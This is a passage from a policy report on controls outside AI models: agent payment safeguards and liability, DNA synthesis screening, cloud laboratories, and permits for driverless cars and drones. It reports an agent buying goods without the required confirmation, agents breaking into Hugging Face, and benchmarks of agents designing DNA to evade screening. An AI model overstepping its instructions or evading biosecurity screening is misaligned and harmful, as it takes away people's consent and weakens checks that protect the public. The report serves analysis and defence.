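In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery, but it went ahead and bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for confirmation before buying anything and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

Most of the checks above would not have prevented the egg purchase. Operator was acting for a real customer, so it would have passed a know-your-agent check, and a $50 spending limit would have allowed the $31 order. Requiring proof that the user had agreed to this particular purchase would have stopped it, provided that software outside the model enforced the requirement. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, works this way, with the user approving every payment through a biometric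 check such as Face ID. OpenAI also plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases, which would make the wallet more convenient but bring back the risk of an unwanted order like this one.

No form of consent covers everything the user would have wanted. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes an agent booking a flight that meets every stated requirement but allows one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck the bags. The signatures would show that the user agreed to the criteria and that the agent kept to them. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) distinguishes authorization to spend from authorization to judge.

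### What the 2026 pilots test

In a live pilot, Visa and two companies that handle business invoices, BILL and Billtrust, let agents pay invoices that the buyer has approved. Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to recognise the agent, and BILL then completes the payment. The pilot mainly tests whether one company can reliably identify an agent that works on another company's platform.

Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, has tested a way to limit an agent's authority. A Hyundai Card agent managed the balance of a euro account in Frankfurt and could request currency trades. A second agent, run by Kinexys, checked the first one's identity and compared each request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed in advance. The Kinexys agent could then make the trade, refuse it or pass it to a person. The companies have completed the first phase, with one agent on each side, and Kinexys plans to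 test one agent dealing with many.

Visa's Agentic Ready programme lets banks test agents' purchases with live cards and real merchants. In September, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began work on a common framework that would let a shop or digital wallet on one network recognise agents from another. In the United States, Mastercard is testing a score that estimates how likely it is that an agent started a payment.

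Everyone in the invoice and currency pilots wants the checks to work, so the pilots are a much better test of whether the checks let honest agents through than of whether they stop dishonest ones. The tasks are also narrow, since the agents don't choose suppliers or negotiate terms. Brodsky expects agent payments to need a person's prior approval until know-your-agent checks are built into payment and anti-fraud systems.

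### Who bears the loss

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that US law cannot hold an AI wallet responsible, so the loss falls on a person or a company. The table gives the most likely result when a user has given an agent the means to pay and the agent goes beyond its instructions. The first three rows follow Goodwin, and the last follows FBT Gibbons.

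| Payment | Rule in the United States | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's debit card or bank transfer | The payment counts as authorised if the consumer supplied the credentials | The consumer, until they tell the bank to stop accepting the agent |
| Consumer's credit card | The agent needs only actual, implied or apparent authority, but the consumer may dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed | The consumer, or the shop if the dispute succeeds |
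| Business payment or wire transfer | The payment binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith | The customer |
| Stablecoin (a cryptocurrency with a fixed value, usually one dollar) | No right to reverse the payment | The consumer |

Lawyers disagree about how settled the first row is. Goodwin considers the division of losses between customers and banks largely settled. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) says more cautiously that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. The official interpretation of the debit rules deals with a consumer who lends a card to someone such as a relative or colleague, and Chargeflow considers it an open question whether an AI agent counts as such a person. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may unintentionally insure agents' errors.

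If an agent wrongly spends $900 from a customer's bank account and the law treats the payment as authorised, the customer loses the full $900. If the law treats it as unauthorised and the customer reports it within two business days, the customer loses at most $50 and the bank has to cover the rest.

The networks and courts may settle other parts of the question. Visa's October rules make the cardholder responsible for whatever an agent provider does but create no new dispute procedure. The user might still sue the provider for breach of contract or exceeding its authority. Goodwin expects the outcome to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

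Whoever bears the loss from a bad payment has the strongest reason to prevent it. If consumers bear it, banks and agent providers have less reason to spend money on checks, and consumers can't inspect an agent's software themselves. Agent providers are best able to add a confirmation step outside the model, and making them liable would give them more reason to do so, though they would probably charge users for the risk.

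### US bills and regulators in December 2026

As of mid-November, Chargeflow had found no law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom specifically for purchases by AI agents. It also found no guidance on agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the debit and credit rules. The bureau is reconsidering who counts as a consumer's representative for access to financial data, but FBT Gibbons points out that the outcome won't determine who pays for a purchase the consumer never wanted. In September, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said this was not the time for new laws on agents and warned companies not to use agents to escape blame.

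The AI AGENT Act, the most detailed bill in Congress, would in part require large platforms to admit registered agents on the same terms as their users. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21. Some services have commercial reasons to refuse agents. Amazon changed its code to keep out competitors' agents, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026), and other companies fear that fewer human visitors will mean less advertising revenue.

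In return, the bill would put duties on the companies that provide agents. Senator Warner's office, in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), describes an FTC registry of trusted agents, technical standards and an obligation to act in the user's best interests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that agents would have to keep records that others can audit, and that the FTC could remove a provider from the registry. A platform could still refuse an agent for good reason, but would have to report the refusal to the FTC. The firm also finds gaps in the bill, which doesn't say how to divide losses from unauthorised actions or deal with an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to the site to be the user.

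Other proposals deal more with dangerous agents than with shopping. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act in September. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that it would set national standards for finding, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents in government and company networks. At a hearing on September 30, Senator Josh Hawley promoted a planned bill that would make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

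The European Commission went further on consent on November 11, when it proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would let consumers choose whether an agent must ask them before every purchase, some purchases or none. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text.

### Cryptocurrency and borrowed accounts

All the card checks work only if the agent pays by card. With Coinbase's x402 system, a website can request payment and an agent can respond with a signed stablecoin payment, without a person taking part. FBT Gibbons concludes that neither the card networks' rules nor the right to dispute a payment applies to these transactions. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze their coins, but they usually do so after the money has moved, at the request of a court or the police.

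Identity checks are possible here too. Lawmakers asked Circle, a large stablecoin issuer, about them in September, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). A criminal who wants to turn cryptocurrency into dollars in a bank usually has to go through an exchange, and exchanges in the United States and many other countries must identify their customers. But a criminal can avoid that check by spending the cryptocurrency directly with sellers who accept it, for example to rent a server or buy stolen passwords. The condition that there is no way round the control is therefore not met for such purchases.

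Using someone else's account is an older way round the same checks. A criminal may use a stolen login or pay a "money mule", a person who lets others move money through their account. In both cases, the account belongs to a real person who passed the bank's identity check. An agent that operates the account through an ordinary browser doesn't need to declare that it is an agent. Know-your-agent checks are good at telling registered agents from unregistered ones that identify themselves as agents, but they don't apply to an agent posing as a person. Mastercard's probability score might catch some of these agents, but it might also stop people who use unusual software for innocent reasons.

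### Fraud has to collect money, but a cyberattack may not

Even imperfect controls can help against large-scale fraud, because criminals must collect the money somewhere. Suppose a gang uses AI to write messages and imitate voices, and wants to take $10 million in 5,000 payments of $2,000 each. If banks close each mule account after 20 payments, the gang needs 250 accounts, but if they close it after five, the gang needs 1,000. Some money still gets through, but each time banks improve their checks, they raise the gang's costs and give the police more accounts to trace.

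Banks can check payments whichever AI model a criminal gang uses. Governments rely on banks in a similar way to enforce export controls. The most useful check is often on the account that receives the money. In many scams the victim makes the payment, so the sender's identity is genuine, the amount is within the limit and the victim has consented. Delaying large payments to new recipients may work better than adding another check on the sender, though it also delays honest payments.

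A cyberattack on a company may require no special tool, only a computer and a network connection, in which case the conditions of need and listing both fail. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network, which nobody was defending, in every completed run. Services inside the target check permissions, but attackers look for flaws that let them avoid those checks, as OpenAI's own agents did in July when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

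Payment controls help against attackers who demand a ransom, because they have to collect it, usually in cryptocurrency. They do nothing about an attacker who wants to steal secrets or shut down a power station. The target of such an attack can repair its software, limit what each login can reach and cancel stolen keys. The model's host may also notice the attack and cut off the attacker's account, unless the host is the attacker.

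## DNA synthesis and remotely operated laboratories

A biological design has no effect until someone makes it, whereas a cyberattack can happen entirely inside computers. To turn the genetic sequence of a virus into a threat, a person or a machine has to build the DNA, put it into living cells and get it to work there. These steps take skill, materials and equipment, and much of the equipment belongs to companies that can refuse a customer. A biological attack therefore comes closer than any other harm people fear from AI to meeting the condition of need.

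*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 participants. Access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete virus-related laboratory tasks, though it helped them get slightly further. In another study, in which all the tasks were done on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. The models in the trial are now old, and a later analysis argues that people overstate how much hands-on skill the work takes. Even if that is right, the user still needs DNA, cells and somewhere to work.

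It is less certain that someone would need synthetic DNA in particular. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without building it from scratch, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by Science. Someone who can take a sample from a laboratory freezer may not have to order a gene. But no laboratory has a sample of a truly new design from an AI model, so someone who wants to make it depends more on synthesis than someone who wants a known organism.

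### How a company screens a DNA order

A researcher who needs a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Screening such an order has four parts.

The company first checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a legitimate use for the product. It then uses software to compare the ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Different DNA sequences can carry the instructions for the same protein, so good software also compares the resulting proteins.

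A match leads to a *follow-up*. Vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses, so an employee asks about the project, and the company then ships the order, refuses it or reports it. Finally, the company keeps *records*. US guidance, as summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, asks everyone who passes on a sequence of concern to verify the recipient and record the transfer. (ASPR is the part of the US health department responsible for preparing for emergencies.)

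A customer's DNA sequence may be worth a lot of money, and a full database of hazardous sequences would be useful to an attacker, so both need to be kept secret. SecureDNA, a screening system, can compare the two without showing either party the other's data.

DNA companies have an advantage over banks because the sequence a customer orders helps show whether the order is dangerous, while a $2,000 transfer looks much the same whatever the money is for. If an AI agent orders a dangerous sequence through an honest scientist's account, the customer check may fail, but the sequence check still works. The sequence check helps less against an insider, such as a virologist who orders a sequence that fits their published work.

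### Two tests of the screening

Much screening software looks for similarity to known hazards, a weakness that AI design tools can exploit. In a study published in Science in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used such tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. They ran the matching DNA sequences through four screening systems, which did not reliably detect them. The team told the people responsible for screening about the problem before publishing the study, and revised software caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers used computer models to predict which versions would work and did not make the proteins.

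The remaining 3% would be a serious gap if an attacker could test designs against the software without placing an order, because about 30 of every 1,000 working designs would get through. An attacker who can test a design only by ordering it risks being reported to the police each time, and doesn't know which designs would work anyway. Access to the screening software therefore needs to be restricted too. According to Chan and colleagues, Wittmann and colleagues also warned that better design tools would soon require stronger screening.

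For the second test, Rey Edison and colleagues divided the genetic material of a controlled virus into pieces and placed real orders for them with 38 companies, 36 of which shipped. No law restricted the individual pieces, so the companies broke no rules. The result still counts against relying on voluntary screening, because it shows how companies respond to an order designed to evade screening.

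Similarity screening also becomes less accurate as researchers add relatives of dangerous organisms to public databases, because a match with a hazard then stands out less from the harmless matches around it. Chan and colleagues want software to assess what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. That is much harder, since predicting the function of an unfamiliar sequence is a research problem.

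### What AI agents can do in a laboratory

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents handle three steps on a possible path to a dangerous sequence. In the first task, an agent designs DNA fragments that a company could make and a laboratory could join together. In the second, it tries to design fragments that screening software won't recognise. In the third, it programs a liquid-handling robot to join the fragments. The first and third tasks are also part of ordinary research.

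The researchers ran eight models ten times on each task. For comparison, they recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience. The biologists had up to five hours per task, could not use AI, and earned $200 for each task they finished.

| Task | Number of experts | Experts' average score | Results for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing fragments | 12 | 33% | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% |
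| Evading screening | 13 | 22% | The agents' weakest task; three models refused every attempt |
| Programming the robot | 9 | 20% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 100% |

Liu and colleagues report that all the models beat the median expert on all three tasks. That can't be quite right for evading screening, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt, leaving nothing to score. The comparison may also overstate the agents' advantage. The experts worked for 175 hours in total, or nearly five hours per submission, so many may have run out of time. Still, a perfect score is far above the specialists' average of 20% on the same task, and developers have since released stronger models.

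The robot programs also worked outside the simulator. In three experiments with a harmless commercial kit, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the program from the kit's instructions and photographs of the robot's deck. A person told the model what was in each container and passed on any error messages. All three runs produced the correct DNA. The model did not have to obtain the materials, load the machine or work out why an experiment had failed, the steps where a beginner would probably struggle.

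The refusals matter for the choice between controlling models and controlling tools because the two open-weight models in the test, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, refused little or nothing. A DNA supplier can screen an order whichever model helped to write it, so its check still applies when the model doesn't refuse. But the second task measures the ability to defeat that check, which will come under more pressure as AI improves.

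### Checking an experiment before it starts

In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in their roadmap *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, consider commercial cloud laboratories a credible way to run experiments remotely. Investors are also funding robotic laboratories for AI-led research. Lila Sciences has raised about half a billion dollars, and Periodic Labs began with $300 million. In the biomedical discoveries by AI systems that the roadmap describes, people still did the physical experiments. Replacing those people with machines also removes someone who might have asked what an experiment was for.

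A cloud laboratory could replace that person with several checks. Before a run, it could verify the customer and ask whether an AI agent wrote the instructions. It could require proof that a supplier had screened any DNA the customer sent in. It could compare the whole set of instructions with the stated purpose and hold anything unusual for a biosafety officer. Chan and colleagues recommend giving laboratory agents as few permissions as possible, requiring a person's approval before safety-critical actions, and logging what the agent does.

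For example, an agent improving an enzyme for washing powder might have permission to change temperatures and quantities within an approved experiment, but it would need a biosafety officer's approval to introduce a new organism. The laboratory could enforce this limit in its own software.

The laboratory can also notice dangerous combinations of steps more easily than most online services can, because it has a single record of all the steps it performs. Its main difficulty is that the instructions may specify only that liquid moves from container 4 to container 9. Unless the laboratory tests the samples, it has to trust the label on container 4. Sequencing the DNA in a sample before the run would help, but it would add cost and delay.

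A customer can get around these checks by dividing the work between laboratories, buying a robot or doing the experiment by hand. In ABC-Bench, agents wrote programs for a fairly cheap robot. The checks therefore do little to stop a trained biologist with a bench. They are more effective against someone who has an AI model but no laboratory skills, who would gain the most from a cloud laboratory.

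US law has barely dealt with remotely operated laboratories. Federal rules govern laboratories that hold listed pathogens, and a 2025 export rule covers some laboratory instruments. But Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that existing policy does not address the dual-use concerns raised by capable models and remotely accessible laboratories.

### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

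The US government published its first screening guidance for DNA companies in 2010, and following it was voluntary. It revised the guidance in 2023, partly because machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench were becoming common (Federal Register, 2023).

The first requirement came on April 29, 2024, with the framework described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Anyone with federal funding for life sciences research had to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from companies that complied with the framework, though companies mostly vouched for their own compliance.

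The framework followed from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. On May 5, 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, a deadline that passed in August. In a letter to the White House science office on June 24, 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote that more than 400 days had passed since the order and that it was unclear whether a new framework existed (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026). He cited an open letter from that month that supported mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories included executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI.

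The White House published a replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. It will take full effect in October 2027. Federally funded researchers will have to buy from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA and RNA) through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They will also have to confirm who their customers are, tell federal authorities about flagged orders and keep their records for at least eight years.

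According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an institution that violates the U.S. DNA screening policy can immediately lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. NIST will also run tests in which its staff act as attackers (red-teaming), instead of relying on companies' own assurances.

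The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, and they include the buyers who worry people most. A supplier that also sells to federally funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with no such customers has little reason to pay for screening. NIST's duties also depend on available funds. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification, but 王 reports that he was not sure NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time.

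### A bill that would cover every seller

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would close the gap for private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on January 29, 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make them, to people in the United States. Because the rules would depend on where the buyer is, they would also apply to foreign sellers.

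| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose purchases it covers | Researchers with federal life sciences funding | Researchers with federal life sciences funding | All buyers in the United States |
| Proof of screening | Mostly the supplier's own statement | Screening services verified by NIST, with red-teaming | Audits, with red-teaming at random intervals |
| Penalty | Compliance is a condition of funding | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | Up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company |
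| Status | Replaced | In full force from October 2027 | Not passed |

Companies that fail an audit or a red-team test would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing their approved status. The attorney general could sue companies that break the screening rules or give false information. The bill leaves unclear whether a hundred unscreened orders would count as one violation or a hundred, which would matter greatly to a large company.

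The bill would ease the burden on honest customers by allowing faster review for universities and other institutions with a good record, and by exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks. Faster review makes sense commercially, but it would also make it easier for a malicious insider at one of these universities to order dangerous DNA.

*AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* supports the bill but objects that it assumes dangerous sequences will look like known pathogens. This objection is only partly fair, because the bill relies on a list but also provides for rapid additions, guidelines for judging new sequences and research on software that predicts what a sequence does. The paper also proposes putting foreign companies that don't screen on the Entity List. That list restricts what people may export to a company, so it could cut off supplies of American equipment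 but would not by itself stop Americans from buying the company's DNA.

As of November 12, neither the bill nor H.R. 10197, a House bill with similar aims introduced on August 31, had passed. NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. The sponsors would have to introduce the combined version as a new bill. A narrower bill, H.R. 3029, which would have NIST develop screening standards, passed the House on July 21, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*.

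The UK government issued guidance in October 2024 that companies follow voluntarily, much as American companies did before the funding condition. The European Commission instead proposed legal duties for sellers in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but US rules give a small company that sells only in its own country no reason to screen.

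### When some sellers don't screen

A buyer turned down by one company can try another. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, hope that by 2030 more than 80% of companies will screen both orders and customers, and that 90% will recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened, a buyer who picked five companies at random would have a 67% chance of finding at least one that didn't.

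The buyer's chances are worse if a refusal leads to a report, because the first company might alert the FBI before the buyer reaches the fifth. They are better if the buyer knows which companies might let an order through, so Monrad and colleagues want attackers to remain unsure. The November policy works against this because the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Researchers need the list to obey the rule, but an attacker can look for companies that are not on it, though some of those may screen anyway. If the law covered every seller, a company missing from the list would be breaking the law and the police could investigate.

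Controls on DNA synthesis can also tolerate very few failures. Once DNA is inside living cells, the cells can copy it, so an attacker may need only one successful order.

### Orders split among suppliers

Even if every company screened, someone could buy harmless-looking pieces from several of them. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cites this as a weakness of the 50-nucleotide threshold in the November policy. A lower threshold would catch shorter pieces but also produce more false alarms, because short sequences appear in many harmless organisms.

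The usual proposal for catching split orders is for companies to send details of their orders to a common system, which can look for pieces that belong together. The November policy requires reports of flagged orders, but these won't help much if no single order looks suspicious enough to flag. S. 3741 goes further and provides for a mechanism, run by the Commerce Department or an independent organisation, to detect orders split across companies.

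The bill requires companies' screening to include the ability to submit information on orders for potential sequences of concern. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* recommends making submission itself mandatory, which seems right, since a missing piece could hide the pattern. But a duty to submit only suspicious orders would leave much of the problem in place, because the system can't find pieces that look innocent on their own unless companies submit those orders too.

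Companies may resist sharing so much commercially valuable information, though methods like SecureDNA's could reduce what they have to reveal. The pattern may also become visible only with the last order, after the earlier pieces have arrived. The system could then stop the final delivery and give the police the buyer's name, if the buyer used the same name each time.

### Machines that make DNA on the bench

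A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA without ordering from an outside company, so the control has to be in the machine. Under the November policy, new machines sold to federally funded researchers must block any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. NTI considers the job-by-job requirement a strength of the policy, because the 2024 framework covered only the sale of machines.

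Screening built into a benchtop DNA synthesiser has to keep working even if the owner tries to disable it. A DNA company's customers have no physical access to its screening computer, but the owner of a benchtop machine can open it, block its internet connection or refuse a software update. Chan and colleagues therefore call for tamper-resistant screening, secure user authorisation, regular updates and checks for hazards spread across short fragments. The machine could also keep a log for inspectors, but they would need to know where the machine is.

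The machines already in laboratories are the bigger problem for now because, as Gronvall points out, the policy covers only new ones. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but doesn't require it, and the owners most likely to refuse are those who want a machine without screening. Synthesisers use up chemicals, so suppliers could refuse to sell them for machines that lack the new controls. That would affect old machines too, but only if owners couldn't easily buy the same chemicals elsewhere.

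## Robots, vehicles and drones

A DNA synthesiser makes only DNA, so its manufacturer can build in a check on every job. No equivalent check exists for a robot arm, because the same movement can stack a box or hit a person. A law on robots, vehicles or drones therefore has to control the whole machine, its parts, the limits in its software, the place where it operates, or its operator.

| What the law controls | Example | Does the control survive a change of AI model? |
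|---|---|---|
| The whole machine | A ban on importing a type of robot | Yes |
| Parts | A licence to buy certain motors | Yes, but the same parts go into many harmless products |
| Software limits | A maximum speed | Only if the limit is outside the model and the owner can't remove it |
| Place | A ban on freeways or on flights near an airport | Yes, but someone has to notice or block a machine that breaks it |
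| Operator | A permit that a company can lose | Yes, if the authorities can find the operator |

A 60 kg robot moving at 2 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 60 × 2², or 120 joules. If a separate controller caps the speed at 0.5 metres per second, the energy drops to 7.5 joules, whichever model sends the commands. A separate controller isn't enough for a two-legged robot, because it can fall. A fall that lowers its centre of mass by 80 cm releases about 470 joules, and cutting the power, a common way to make an industrial arm safe, may cause one.

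### California's permits for driverless cars

California controls driverless cars mainly by licensing their operation. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which includes commercial service. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that the vehicle is safe.

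The application states where, when and in what conditions the cars will drive. The California DMV's rules, the *Order to Adopt*, require the company to certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside those limits. The company needs new approval to add a type of road, an area or a vehicle model, to change the hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, but the rules don't list new driving software as a change that needs approval.

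A company can therefore replace the model that drives its cars and keep its permit, as long as the change doesn't alter any of the listed conditions or add self-driving functions the company hasn't disclosed. This lets companies fix faults quickly, and the rules require them to make updates needed for safety. But the test miles used to get the permit may come from software that the cars no longer run.

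The regulator also learns little about rare accidents from test miles. Self-driving cars from Cruise, which was owned mostly by General Motors, had covered more than five million miles before one of them was involved in injuring a pedestrian. If such injuries happen once every five million miles, a 50,000-mile test has about a 1% chance of including one. The regulator will learn about most dangerous faults only once the cars are in service, and much of its information will come from the company.

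### What the DMV knew about the Cruise accident

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over, so the car drove about 20 feet farther with the woman underneath, reaching 7 miles per hour.

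Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car then moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on October 13.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel gave a different account in its investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities regulator. The firm concluded that Cruise staff played or tried to play the full 45-second video, but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. A forensic review could not establish which video the DMV saw. More than 100 employees had received information about the dragging before the meeting, but the staff who attended relied on the video and did not describe what had happened.

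Other agencies had better information. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, received the full video within hours of its own meeting with Cruise. San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments watched it that afternoon and discussed the dragging. The DMV, which could take the cars off California's roads, waited ten days for its copy.

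On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the agency said, among other reasons, that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The company soon paused driverless service in all its markets and recalled 950 driving systems to fix their software.

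The permit let the DMV stop the whole California fleet without first finding out why the software had failed. This power is useful when every car runs the same program, because a fault in one car is likely to be in all of them. But the driverless cars could stay on the road for 22 days after the accident, partly because the DMV didn't know a fact that Cruise knew.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's staff had set out to mislead regulators. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. The law professor Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).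 NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reporting (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, 2024). The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding.

### Narrower restrictions in 2026

The 2026 rules should give the DMV more information. Companies must report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck, and a company that doesn't answer the DMV's questions can lose its permit. Since July, police have been able to send a company a notice when its car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes.

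The rules still have a gap that would have mattered in the Cruise case. They require each car to have a recorder that keeps sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but not from afterward, which is when Cruise's car dragged the woman.

The DMV can now also impose limits short of suspension, such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours, fewer types of road or a requirement to have a person in the car. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from California's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and that another appeared to try to bypass a police traffic break. Waymo had already been under restrictions and made corrections after similar incidents in May.

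Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States, although the order applied only to California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

The freeway ban is a good example of a control that doesn't depend on the model. The DMV did not have to work out why the software misjudged roadworks, or trust that another update would fix it. Waymo could keep serving ordinary streets, whereas Cruise had lost its whole driverless service in the state.

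### Machinery law and drone rules

The European Union regulates industrial robots as products. Its Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, with stricter requirements for safety, cybersecurity and AI functions, according to RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks before they sell it, and an outside body must assess some machines whose safety functions use machine learning. A business that later changes a machine or its software can take on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard that requires new protective measures. Unlike California's permit rules, European law could therefore require a new assessment when a business replaces a machine's AI model.

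The AI requirements are unfinished, however. In May 2026, the EU removed machinery from the direct high-risk rules of its AI Act, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to add the missing safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) fear that workers will lack protection until then. They imagine a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, and that keeps no record to help the driver find out why.

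Product-safety law works best when the manufacturer wants to sell legally and the user wants a safe machine. It can protect a warehouse worker from a badly designed robot, but it generally doesn't involve checking who buys the robot or what they plan to do with it.

Drone rules deal more with who is flying and where. In the United States, owners must register most drones that weigh more than 250 grams. Drones that need registration must generally also broadcast a remote identification signal with an identifying number, the drone's position and that of the pilot or the take-off point. Pilots need permission to fly near many airports, and the authorities can close other airspace, such as over a wildfire. These rules apply whether a person or an AI model steers the drone.

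Compliance is hard to measure because receivers for identification signals detect only the drones that send them. In January 2025, a man flew a small drone into closed airspace over a Los Angeles wildfire, lost sight of it and hit a firefighting aircraft. Investigators traced him and he pleaded guilty, but the collision had already put the aircraft out of service. Software that keeps drones out of closed airspace could prevent some such accidents. DJI, the largest drone maker, used to block flights in some restricted areas, but in January 2025 it replaced the blocks for US customers with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

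### Import bans and safety standards for humanoid robots

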